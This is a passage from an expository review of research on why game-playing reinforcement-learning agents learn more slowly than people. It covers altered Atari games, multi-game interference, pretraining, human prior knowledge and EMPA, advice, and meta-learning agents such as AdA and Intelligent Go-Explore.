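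People coped with altered games much better than the agents did. About 130 volunteers, who were not selected for skill at games, each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Their scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

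People had an advantage in this comparison because they could keep learning during the altered game, which they always played last, while the agents' weights were fixed. Practice may explain some of their improvement. But it cannot explain why the agents did so much worse, because an agent with fixed weights should still do about as well when its opponent or obstacles become less of a threat.

The study did not include Go-Explore, Agent57 or MuZero. All three also train on a single version of each game, so they could learn shortcuts too, but they might score better or worse on the altered games.

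### Whether the network or the training is at fault

One possible remedy is to give the agent a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents. Changes of colour barely affected them, but most changes to the rules or the layout still lowered their scores sharply. The best agent, which makes decisions with a tree of simple rules, lost less than 30% of its score on 9 of the 15 games. An agent can therefore be told which object is the opponent's bat and still rely on it for the wrong reason.

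The networks can learn the altered games. In *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced these games, agents using two standard algorithms, PPO and C51, learned to play Pong with the lazy enemy when they trained on that version. In the original game, the agent has no reason to prefer the ball to the bat, because it can use either to work out where to move. Training on a single version of each game is a choice of protocol, but the method itself is limited because, when several cues work equally well, it does not favor the one that will still work elsewhere.

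The same joystick action can also do different things in different games. The button fires a gun in River Raid and throws a punch in Boxing, but a network trained on one game links particular patterns on the screen directly to particular actions. Even if the network had learned to recognise a ladder, it would still have to discover which action climbs it in a new game.

### Why one network for many games is difficult

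Training one network on many games should make shortcuts that work in only one game less useful. But the games share the same weights, so an update that improves play in one can make it worse in another, an effect called interference. For example, suppose the network detects a small bright object falling towards the player. In Breakout it is a ball and the player should move under it, while in Space Invaders it is a bomb and the player should move away.

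Differences in reward scale cause a second conflict. The human reference score is about 42,000 on Seaquest and 15 on Pong. If a network's predictions were wrong by 10% of these scores, the error would be about 4,200 points on Seaquest and 1.5 on Pong. Many training methods square the error, which would give Seaquest about eight million times as much influence as Pong.

A common solution is to reduce every reward to its sign, so that any gain counts as 1 and any loss as −1. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining* for JOWA, a single network that plays 15 Atari games. But the agent can then no longer distinguish a large treasure from a small one. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided this problem in Go-Explore because the exploration phase had already found the rewards in each game, so the program could choose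 a suitable scale before training the policy, which an agent that hasn't yet found a reward cannot do.

The best direct evidence of interference comes from comparing the same method on one game and on many. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that UniZero, an agent that learns a model and plans with it, performed much worse when one network had to learn several Atari games. The paper compares its new multi-game agent, ScaleZero, with 26 UniZero agents, one for each game. It treats the single-game agents' scores as an upper bound, although a network that benefited from transfer should be able to beat them.

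### How well the multi-game agents play

JOWA learns only from recordings of other agents' play. Its network predicts the next screen, the reward and whether the game will end, and estimates the value of each action. Cheng and colleagues found that the prediction task keeps the value estimates stable in large networks. Their largest version, with 150 million weights, reached 78.9% of the human reference on its training games.

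*MHWA* (2026) describes a later network that tries to reduce interference directly. Parts of it consist of four "experts", or smaller networks, and a router sends each piece of input to two of them. The router uses the current input and a summary of recent play, so different situations can use different weights. The paper compares it with earlier multi-game agents on 14 games:

| Agent | Weights, in millions | Human-normalised score, middle half of results | Games above human reference |
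|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task imitation (MTBC) | 120 | 29% | 4 |
| Scaled-QL (2023) | 80 | 44% | 3 |
| Multi-game Decision Transformer (2022) | 200 | 54% | 3 |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | 200 | 55% | 3 |
| JOWA | 150 | 83% | 6 |
| MHWA | 77 | 87% | 5.7 on average |

These scores are far below those of specialists. On Seaquest, JOWA scored 2,725 and MHWA 1,215, compared with almost a million for Agent57. Interference is one possible cause, but the multi-game agents also had far less data and could not try actions for themselves. None of the 14 games is Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall or Private Eye, so the results provide little evidence about hard exploration.

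The design of the network matters a lot even with the same data. In a matched comparison, a 70-million-weight version of JOWA scored 53% and MHWA scored 88%. In smaller tests on six games, replacing MHWA's experts with one shared network of the same total size lowered the score from 56% to 45%, as expected if the games interfere with each other. Removing the slower updating of the summary lowered it to 21%. MHWA's advantage therefore seems to depend at least as much on how it tracks events over time as on keeping games apart.

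Work on other tasks also suggests that interference can be reduced. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) trained single agents on large collections of tasks, most of which involve controlling simulated bodies. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict what will happen next but never plans with those predictions. With 10 million steps of experience, it matched or beat Newt, which plans with a learned model, in all ten groups of tasks.

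Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that good descriptions of the input matter more than planning, as BBF's results suggested for single Atari games. In their tests on two individual tasks, enlarging PPO's network helped little unless the network also learned to predict. But a simpler agent without MR.Q's learned descriptions also matched or beat Newt in the four groups where they tested it, so MR.Q's lead over Newt does not by itself prove that prediction caused that lead.

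Interference is thus a limit of current methods, not just a result of the benchmark's rules. But how much occurs depends heavily on the network's design, and ordinary Atari training avoids it by using a new network for each game.

### What pretraining saves on an unseen game

How quickly a network learns a new game matters more for sample efficiency than how well it plays its training games. Cheng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning JOWA, which means continuing to train its existing weights, on five Atari games it had not seen. They used 5,000 recorded decisions per game, which is less than six minutes of play if each decision lasts four frames. JOWA then reached 64.7% of DQN's score, with both scores adjusted for random play. MHWA reached 64.3% in the same test.

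That is far less than the 200 million frames DQN normally uses, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because DQN has to find its rewards by playing, while JOWA received recordings that already showed useful behaviour. JOWA's six minutes therefore don't include the search that makes Montezuma's Revenge require so much experience. JOWA also receives a label for the game it is playing, and has to learn what the label means when the game is new.

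A fairer way to measure how much pretraining helps is to compare the pretrained network with an untrained one that receives the same recordings. *NitroGen* (2026) makes this comparison for a network pretrained on a wide range of video games. The researchers left one game out of the pretraining, then trained both the pretrained network and a new one on it with equal data and computation. Pretraining raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a game viewed from above at an angle and 25% in a three-dimensional role-playing game. The largest gain on any type of task was 52%, with 30 hours of data.

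These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a completion rate of 50% to 55%. They show that something useful carries over to a new game, but the network without pretraining was not drastically worse. They also don't measure sample efficiency, which here means how much less data the pretrained network would need to reach the same score.

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) examines whether pretraining on a wider variety of games helps a model learn a new one. The researchers pretrained nine models on up to 20 simple games made of coloured cells. They then trained each model on 1,000 recorded steps of human play in each of five new games and tested how well it predicted the next screen.

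Before this extra training, none of the models predicted more than 3% of screens in the new games exactly. After it, the models pretrained on more games made fewer errors, with gains continuing up to the full set of 20. For a similar amount of data, a few recordings from each of 20 games generally worked better than many recordings from fewer games. Pretraining on a wider variety of games therefore made the models better at learning a new game from a short sample.

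By another measure, the share of changed cells whose colour the model predicted wrongly, error fell from 35.2% to 31.5% as the number of games rose to eight, and then levelled off. Each model was pretrained only once, and the researchers had tuned the extra training on the same five games. The experiment also measures only prediction, and a model that predicts the next screen well may still not show an agent where to look for a reward.

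In all these tests on Atari and other video games, the agent had recordings of play from the new game. The tests support the idea that networks can reuse what they have learned, but they do not show that a pretrained agent would find the first key in Montezuma's Revenge sooner than an untrained one. To do that, the agent would have to use its earlier experience to decide what to try before it had seen anyone succeed.

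### Networks that stop learning

A person usually learns games one after another, but JOWA and MR.Q train on a mixture of all their tasks at once. Training on one task after another would risk the catastrophic forgetting that causes detachment. It would also risk loss of plasticity, in which a network trained for a long time on changing tasks becomes worse at learning anything new.

A network can lose plasticity when some of its units get stuck outputting zero. Many networks contain units that output zero whenever their total input is negative, and training can adjust a unit's incoming weights only when its output is above zero. If an update moves those weights so far that the unit outputs zero for every screen, the unit stops learning. A new game can cause large updates that leave more units stuck, so less of the network can adapt to the next game.

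This can happen within a single game too, because an agent's experience changes as it improves. Obando-Ceron and colleagues list loss of plasticity as one of the instabilities that make deep reinforcement learning resource-intensive and hold back training on many tasks. BBF's partial restarts are indirect evidence of a similar problem, although they may help mainly by stopping the network from fitting its early experience too closely.

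Go-Explore, Agent57 and MuZero start each game with new weights. This is a choice of protocol, but it also protects them from loss of plasticity, which therefore cannot explain why they learn so slowly at the start of a game. Simply keeping the old weights might not help, though. An Agent57 network already trained on 56 games might recognise a ladder in the 57th but, having lost plasticity, learn to use it more slowly than a new network would.

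## The case that people start with knowledge agents lack

Someone playing Montezuma's Revenge for the first time can guess that ladders are for climbing, that the skull is dangerous and that the key is worth reaching. Go-Explore, Agent57 and MuZero start without this knowledge and need more play to compensate. One group of cognitive scientists argues that this knowledge is the main reason people learn new games so quickly.

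### Intuitive theories

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) describe this knowledge as a set of intuitive theories, which are beliefs about causes that people use to predict and explain events. Two of these theories, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, appear in infancy. At two months, infants already expect an object to keep existing, to move along a smooth path and not to pass through other objects. Infants also expect agents to have goals and to pursue them efficiently.

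With these theories, a player can rule out most possibilities before trying anything. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping on moving ice floes while avoiding birds, bears and the water. A person can see a half-built igloo and guess that the goal is to finish it, whereas DQN relies on the points it earns for each floe. People can also learn by watching an experienced player. If that player avoids the birds, an onlooker can infer that birds are dangerous without touching one.

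DQN trained on Frostbite for 924 hours and scored less than a tenth as much as a professional player who had practised for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video, and within 20 minutes of practice both had beaten the professional's average score. The later agents EfficientZero and BBF roughly match the human reference after two hours on games that are easy to explore. But people understand the basic idea of Frostbite within a few minutes, and after that much play the DQN agents of the time were still about as bad as random play.

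Lake and colleagues also point out that a person who can play Frostbite can switch to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible or touching each floe exactly once, with little or no further practice, while a DQN would need retraining. This suggests that people learn how the game works separately from how to score in it.

These comparisons show that people and DQN learn differently, but not that prior knowledge is the cause. To test whether it is, researchers have to remove that knowledge.

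### Redrawing a game to hide what people know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied players' prior knowledge by changing how a game looked. They built a platform game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and enemies. Other versions kept the same layout, reward and shortest route but hid some visual information. They recruited 120 people online for each version. Nobody was told the goal or played more than one version.

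| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
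| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of this visual knowledge hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Players also explored in a different order. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first, so the others could not guess from the game's appearance what they had to do.

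The most useful knowledge was very general. Players took about two and a half minutes longer when they could not recognise the objects, and another 3.4 minutes longer when decoys also hid where the objects were. Without decoys, they could still head for anything that stood out. They also relied heavily on assuming that things that look alike behave alike, so after learning how one ladder worked, they could use all the others. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys had a smaller effect, raising the time to about three minutes.

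The altered versions might just have been harder to see. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven agent on smaller versions of the game, since the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or how platforms differed from empty space did not significantly affect the agent. But it needed about twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applies the same visual filters all over the screen. So the agent had one useful piece of prior knowledge, from the design of its network.

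A simpler game that both people and the agent played gives a rough measure of how much of the gap this knowledge explains. People needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent about four million actions, a ratio of roughly 1,300. With unfamiliar textures, people needed 6,500 and the agent's total hardly changed, so the ratio fell to about 600. Even in the version of the larger game with everything hidden, 20 minutes at the same rate would be about 60,000 key presses, far fewer than the agent needed on the easier game. Many players gave up on that version, so 20 minutes may understate its difficulty. Hiding visual knowledge still left people with an advantage over the agent. They knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that a game has a goal, and they may also learn more from each attempt.

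Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space around them. All 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent acting at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### EMPA: rules as short programs

If intuitive theories help people learn quickly, an agent that starts with similar theories should learn quickly too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such an agent, EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*.

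EMPA represents a game as a short program in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which has three parts. The first says how each kind of object moves, for example at random, in a straight line or towards another object. The second says what happens when two kinds of object touch, and the third says when the player wins or loses. A simplified program for Zelda, one of the test games, might read:

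- Spiders move at random.
- A spider destroys the player's character on contact.
- The character picks up a key on contact.
- A character holding a key removes the door on contact.
- The player wins when there are no doors left.

Even with only ten kinds of object, the language can describe more than 10³⁷ different games. EMPA compares candidate programs using Bayes' rule:

probability of the rules given the play ∝ probability of the play given the rules × prior probability of the rules

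EMPA gives every program the same prior probability, so it ranks them by how well they explain what has happened. Each time objects collide, a program scores 1 − ε if it explains every event and all the events it predicts happen. Otherwise it scores ε, a small number.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a spider touches the character and destroys it. A program in which spiders are deadly scores 0.99, and one in which they are only obstacles scores 0.01. If the two were equally probable before, the first is now 99 times as probable as the second, and another death would raise that to 9,801 times. So EMPA needs very few collisions to learn that spiders are dangerous. In the tests, people and EMPA touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN, a version of DQN with more reliable value estimates, typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

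This speed depends on assuming that all objects of one kind behave alike and that the same contact always has the same effect. When an observation contradicts a rule, EMPA adds a condition to it, such as requiring the character to hold a key.

### Exploring by planning contacts

These assumptions also make exploration much easier. One contact between two kinds of object reveals nearly everything about how they interact, so EMPA aims to bring together every pair of kinds it has not yet seen touch. Ten kinds form only 45 pairs. E3, the 2002 algorithm that plans routes to unfamiliar states, fails on Atari because the games have too many states to list. EMPA lists interactions between kinds of object instead, and what it learns in one place applies everywhere.

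In Zelda, EMPA first watches the spiders move, then plans paths to an object of each kind. After picking up the key, it tries to touch everything again, since holding a key might let it pass through walls or survive a spider. It then finds that the door now ends the level. On a new level with the same kinds of object, it can go straight to the key and then the door.

To plan, EMPA uses its most probable program as a simulator and searches through imagined sequences of actions. It values an imagined state *s* as

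V(s) = goal reward + subgoal reward + goal-gradient reward

If EMPA infers that collecting every diamond wins the game, its goal is to have no diamonds left. Picking up one diamond is a subgoal, and moving closer to the nearest diamond earns the goal-gradient reward. EMPA works out these rewards from the rules, so it can favor one route over another before it has ever scored. MuZero's search had no reliable way to compare its options at that stage. EMPA also discards simulated states that contain nothing new, and it replans when the game differs from its predictions in a way that matters.

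### The test on 90 games

Tsividis and colleagues started with 27 games, 17 of them from a video game AI competition, and made variants with different objects or rules, for a total of 90 games. Each game had four to six levels. The 300 human participants played six games each, so each game had 20 players. Participants were told which keys to use but not what the keys did or how to win.

Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, and the colours differed between players, so people could not rely on knowing what a key or a spider looks like. This resembles the version of Dubey's game with unrecognisable objects. People still typically learned a game within several hundred actions, so their speed must have come from something more general than recognising objects by their appearance.

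The researchers measured learning efficiency, κ, as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps to completion)

A step here is one action by the player. In Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which unlocks the exit. EMPA learned as fast as the median person and solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps. At exactly 1,000 steps, this gives

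κ = (5/5) × (5/1,000) = 0.005

DDQN won the first level as quickly as people did but took 250,000 steps to finish the second, and never solved another in a million steps. Counting the steps up to its last success gives

κ = (2/5) × (2/250,000) = 0.0000032

which is about 1,600 times lower. Counting the full million steps would make it about 6,000 times lower.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, in either direction, on 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people on roughly two thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22. Rainbow did no better on average.

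Matching people to within a factor of ten is a loose standard, and it applies only to the number of actions. The games paused while EMPA planned, and EMPA could use up to 24 hours of computing per game, whereas people had to play in real time.

DDQN was also a weak baseline. It chose its actions mostly at random early in training, and people usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, so the comparison is largely between people and random play. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the result should not surprise anyone, and say they included DDQN to measure how much human-like knowledge could help. They did not test an agent with a strong novelty bonus like Agent57's, or one that plans with a learned model. *Reason to Play* (2026) later compared large reasoning models with people learning games.

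### What happens without directed exploration

The researchers then removed parts of EMPA. In one test they replaced its planned contacts with ε-greedy exploration. This version could still learn rules and plan how to win, but it relied on random actions to discover anything new. It failed about as often as DDQN, and did especially badly on games where a player has to do several things in order before finding out how to win. Removing the subgoals, the goal gradients or the filter on imagined states also left EMPA unable to solve even one level of some games.

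EMPA's rule language makes it fast only if it uses that language to decide where to go next. An agent that knows how games usually work but acts at random will still rarely reach a distant key. Prior knowledge therefore competes less with the exploration explanation than it first appears to, because much of its value comes from making exploration efficient.

### What the programmers supplied

The main objection to EMPA is that its designers gave it much of what it would otherwise have to learn. It receives a list of objects with their kinds and positions and the events that occur when they collide, rather than the screen image. Its designers also specify in advance which object it controls and which objects are walls. EMPA writes its theories in VGDL, the language the competition's designers used to write their games, so the true rules are nearly always among the programs it can consider.

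Tsividis and colleagues reply that they wanted to model how people learn, and people do not start from zero either. They chose to begin with the knowledge people bring to a game and ask how someone could use it. They also accept that EMPA might not work as well in environments that fit its language less closely.

The reply is reasonable for a theory of human learning, but it is less useful for comparing EMPA with agents that learn from pixels, since those agents have to discover objects before they can learn rules about them. EMPA shows that the right knowledge is enough for human-like efficiency on these games, but it does not show that people's knowledge takes this form or that an agent could acquire it.

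But giving an agent a list of objects does not by itself make it efficient. Keramati, Whang and colleagues (2018) tested this on Pitfall in *Fast Exploration with Simplified Models and Approximately Optimistic Planning*. Their agent, SOORL, received the objects, a set of possible rule types and some ready-made combinations of actions. It learned simple rules for how objects move and planned routes to interactions it had not yet seen.

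In more than 80% of runs, SOORL collected treasure within 50 episodes, or at most 17 hours of play under the game's 20-minute timer. Giving DQN and DDQN the same objects and actions did not improve their scores. SOORL still played poorly, averaging −194 points per episode, and Keramati and colleagues say it is unfair to compare it directly with agents that learn from pixels. But the result suggests that an agent needs both knowledge of objects and a way to use that knowledge to explore.

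Later systems have relaxed some of EMPA's restrictions. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) concedes that VGDL covers only simple collisions and that researchers usually have to design a separate set of possible rules for each type of game. In the paper's agent, TheoryCoder, a large language model writes the rules in Python, a general-purpose language, and corrects them when their predictions fail. TheoryCoder still needed hand-written concepts such as "move to". *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which creates these concepts itself after seeing a few unrelated examples.

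Both versions still need the coordinates of objects. So does the method in *PoE-World* (2025), which builds program-like models of Pong and Montezuma's Revenge from a few demonstrations. The systems that use a language model also have a new source of prior knowledge, because the model was trained on a huge amount of text, some of it about games.

### Learning from advice

People also learn about new games from one another. Colas, Mills and colleagues studied this in *Language and Experience* (2025), using ten VGDL games and 120 people, who each played five of the games. A third learned only by playing. The others also read advice from an earlier player, which was a person for one group and a computer model for the other.

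The model resembles EMPA but can also learn from written advice. It multiplies the usual Bayesian score for a set of rules by a language model's estimate of the probability that someone who believed those rules would have written the advice. If the advice is to avoid yellow at all costs, rules under which yellow objects kill the player become more probable even before the player has touched one.

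Without advice, the median participant solved nine of the ten games within ten lives, and the model solved all ten. DDQN did not complete any levels within the same limit. A language model playing without explicit rules or a planner completed at most one level in any game, and none in seven of the ten.

Advice from people reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for human players and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the model. Warnings cut deaths by 37% to 67% in four of the games. Advice helped least in games that depend on quick reactions, where knowing the rules is not enough.

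It could also do harm. In one game, a person and a copy of the model both received a false warning about harmless green blocks, and neither touched one in the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average.

The model's advice helped people about as much as advice from other people did. In chains of ten copies of the model, each copy had only two lives before writing a message for the next. Later copies generally did better than the first, though performance sometimes slipped back in the two games that were hardest to describe. Like EMPA, the model received symbols and a suitable rule language, so the study does not answer the objection about built-in knowledge, but it shows that a few sentences can replace some of the exploration a player would otherwise need.

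### Where the knowledge could come from

Lake and colleagues argue only that people have intuitive theories by the time they play a new game, whether through evolution, experience or both. In *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues responded to commentators who disagreed about where this knowledge comes from and whether it consists of explicit symbols or patterns in a network.

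If experience can supply the knowledge, an agent might acquire it by training on enough games. In 2016, Lake and colleagues doubted that this would work with ordinary networks. They cited an agent that, after training on 13 Atari games, needed one or two million frames instead of four or five million to reach certain scores in a new game. That is still five to nine hours of play, and they found informally that people needed only a few minutes. They thought a network would also need separate representations of objects and causes that it could recombine in a new game.

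Tsividis and colleagues are more open to the possibility. They expect any system that learns as fast as people to benefit from knowledge like EMPA's, but they leave open whether programmers have to build it in. One alternative they suggest is meta-learning, in which a system trains on many tasks to get better at learning new ones.

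## The case that fast adaptation is learned across many environments

People may learn new games quickly because they have spent their lives learning new things. Go-Explore, Agent57 and MuZero lack this practice because each trains on one game at a time. If this explains the gap, an agent could learn to learn quickly by training slowly on a great many different environments.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied this idea to deep reinforcement learning. They noted that DQN needed nearly 40 days of play for one Atari game, while the human tester had two hours. They attributed the difference largely to the lack of a good prior, which forces an agent to rebuild its knowledge of the world from scratch. Lake and colleagues gave much the same explanation that year. Duan and colleagues wanted training to supply both the useful knowledge and the method of using it, whereas EMPA's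 designers wrote the knowledge into the program.

### Training for several episodes at once

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high return in one environment. Meta-reinforcement learning looks for a way of learning that earns a high return in environments the agent has not met before. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give an objective that amounts to

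J(θ) = expected value of (G₍K+1₎ + … + G₍H₎), for an environment M drawn from p(M)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and p(M) is the distribution of training environments. The agent plays H episodes in each environment, and G is its return in one episode. Returns from the first K episodes do not count, so with K = 0 every episode counts.

Suppose a treasure lies behind one of four doors and stays there for five episodes. The agent opens one door per episode and earns a point each time it finds the treasure. An agent that forgets everything between episodes finds it a quarter of the time, so it earns 1.25 points on average. An agent that remembers can try each door in turn until it finds the treasure, then open that door in every remaining episode. It earns 5, 4, 3 or 2 points, depending on where the treasure is, for an average of 3.5. If the first three episodes don't count toward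 the score, it can use them to open three different doors, which is enough to locate the treasure, and then always earn both remaining points.

Opening a door with nothing behind it earns no reward at the time but raises the return in later episodes, so training favours it. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, this makes the balance between exploring and exploiting implicit in the objective. The designer does not need to add a novelty bonus.

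### How a network adapts with fixed weights

The agent in RL² is a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next. At every step it receives the latest observation, its last action, the reward, and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets when the environment changes.

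A standard learning algorithm adjusts the weights slowly, over many environments, and they come to encode a procedure for learning. The weights then stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new environment in context, meaning that only its hidden state changes from one episode to the next. The hidden state stores what the agent has found out about that environment.

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on rows of slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, compared with 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that mathematicians designed for this problem, and 5.0 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 wins and the Gittins index 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to copy the Gittins index, it did as well as the index, so the network could carry out a better strategy than its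 original training had found.

That shortfall points to a problem with the whole approach, because an agent can learn how to explore only if some of its attempts during training succeed. If rewards were as hard to find in every training environment as they are in Montezuma's Revenge, the slow stage would have nothing to learn from. A meta-learning agent therefore needs training environments that range from easy to hard, and a way to choose among them.

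### AdA: 25 billion tasks

DeepMind built both into AdA (Adaptive Agent), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023). AdA was trained in XLand 2.0, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds containing coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. The program can hide the rules, so the agent has to find them by experiment, and some rules are traps that destroy an object the agent needs.

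An episode, which the AdA paper calls a trial, lasts 10 to 40 seconds. During training, AdA played each task one to six times in a row, keeping its memory throughout. Most tasks drawn at random were too easy or too hard for it to learn from, so the program kept an archive of those on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible. It drew training tasks from the archive and replaced them as AdA improved. Agents trained this way adapted much better than agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random.

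The single-player version trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. If a step is one decision, taken every four frames at 30 frames a second, that is about 420 years of play, or 70% of what MuZero used on all 57 Atari games combined.

Bauer and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator that were not in its training set. Allowing it more episodes raised its final score on more than 80% of these tasks. They also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-made tasks. In one of these, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the player combines the right pair of objects, and another destroys the objects if the player combines the wrong pair. AdA tried different combinations in its first episodes. Once it had found the right one, it gathered the objects more and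 more directly, and by the eighth episode it scored nearly as well as a version given extra training on the test tasks.

People and AdA both improved with more episodes, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as fast. This is good evidence that AdA learns at a human pace in this kind of world. The results are weaker evidence about which plays better, because the people reported lag that may have lowered their scores. The people had also done 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works, so they, like AdA, had experience with XLand before the test.

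### What the training leaves out

AdA tends to fail in situations that its training rarely covered. For example, people could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, where AdA was trained. Showing AdA a demonstration in the first episode improved its results on the typical task, but even human demonstrations could not make up for what the training tasks lacked.

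The number of training tasks and the number of episodes per task also mattered. Agents trained on 25 billion tasks scored higher than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was larger for larger networks. When trained with at most six episodes per task, AdA stopped improving after about 13 episodes. When the researchers raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened its memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour.

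Memory was essential for adapting in these worlds. A plain recurrent network, the design used in RL², failed to adapt, but it recovered most of the lost performance when it could access stored records of earlier moments instead of relying on one hidden state. AdA uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which accesses earlier moments in the same way.

According to Beck and colleagues, meta-reinforcement learning improves sample efficiency on new tasks but requires much more training beforehand, and the learning procedure it produces may work poorly outside the kinds of environment it was trained on.

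### Spreading the cost of training

Whether the bargain pays depends on how often the agent uses what it has learned. If training costs T and the agent then adapts to N new environments at a cost of a each, the average cost per environment is

T/N + a

For AdA, T is 100 billion steps. Thirteen episodes at the maximum length come to 3,900 steps, which can serve as a.

| New tasks, N | Share of training, T/N | Total per task, T/N + a | Equivalent play per task |
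|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 420 years |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 100 million | 154 days |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 103,900 | 3.8 hours |
| 1 billion | 100 | 4,000 | 9 minutes |

Using AdA's training for a single task saves no experience. If learning each task from scratch took 100 million steps, AdA would require less total experience after about 1,000 tasks. The average experience per task would then keep falling towards a, the only part that a test on a new task measures.

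In this formula, dividing T among more tasks does not help if a is large, and a is small only for tasks that resemble those in training. AdA, for example, did not solve the tool task in thirteen episodes.

### Choosing where to explore with a language model

XLand's designers had to build a task generator. Training on text and images from the internet gives large language models a broad ability to adapt. They too can respond to the record of recent events without any change in their weights. Unlike the networks pretrained on recordings of many games, they can also take in a written description of a game they have never seen.

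Lu, Hu and Clune (2024), in *Intelligent Go-Explore*, used such a model to replace the hand-made rules of Go-Explore. The archive and the resets stay, but the model, GPT-4 in most of the experiments, now makes three decisions:

1. It reads the list of saved states and picks the most promising one to return to.
2. It chooses the actions to try from there, with a list of those it has already tried in that state.
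3. It judges whether each new state is interesting enough to keep.

Because the model makes the third decision instead of a programmer's rule, the search can keep a discovery that nobody thought to define in advance.

They tested the method on arithmetic puzzles, on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, and on text adventures. In the adventure Coin Collector, which hides a coin in a maze of rooms, no other method they tried found the coin. The model had picked out rooms with unexplored exits and dropped those it had exhausted, much as a systematic search would. They also took the model's decisions away one at a time:

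| Version | Arithmetic puzzles solved | BabyAI, "put next to" task | Cooking adventure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of where to return | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state kept | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three changes | 61% | 4% | 0% |
| Original Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions hurt performance most in all three games, although the choice of where to return also mattered in the two longer ones. Earlier results from the policy-based version of Go-Explore had suggested the same.

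The last row is a harsh test of the original Go-Explore, which was designed for searches of millions or billions of steps but had only 250 in BabyAI. Lu and colleagues also compare those 250 steps with the 1.5 million that an earlier language-model agent used in reinforcement learning. But the earlier agent's training produced a policy it could reuse, while Intelligent Go-Explore searches each task separately, with resets, and needs to succeed only once. Prior knowledge also matters, since a player who already knows that food goes in an oven has a head start in a cooking adventure, so we can't tell from these results how much of the performance comes from skill at exploring.

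### ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark released in March 2026, removes much of that head start. It consists of 135 original turn-based games, of which 25 are public and 110 are private. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on the kind of knowledge infants have, about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

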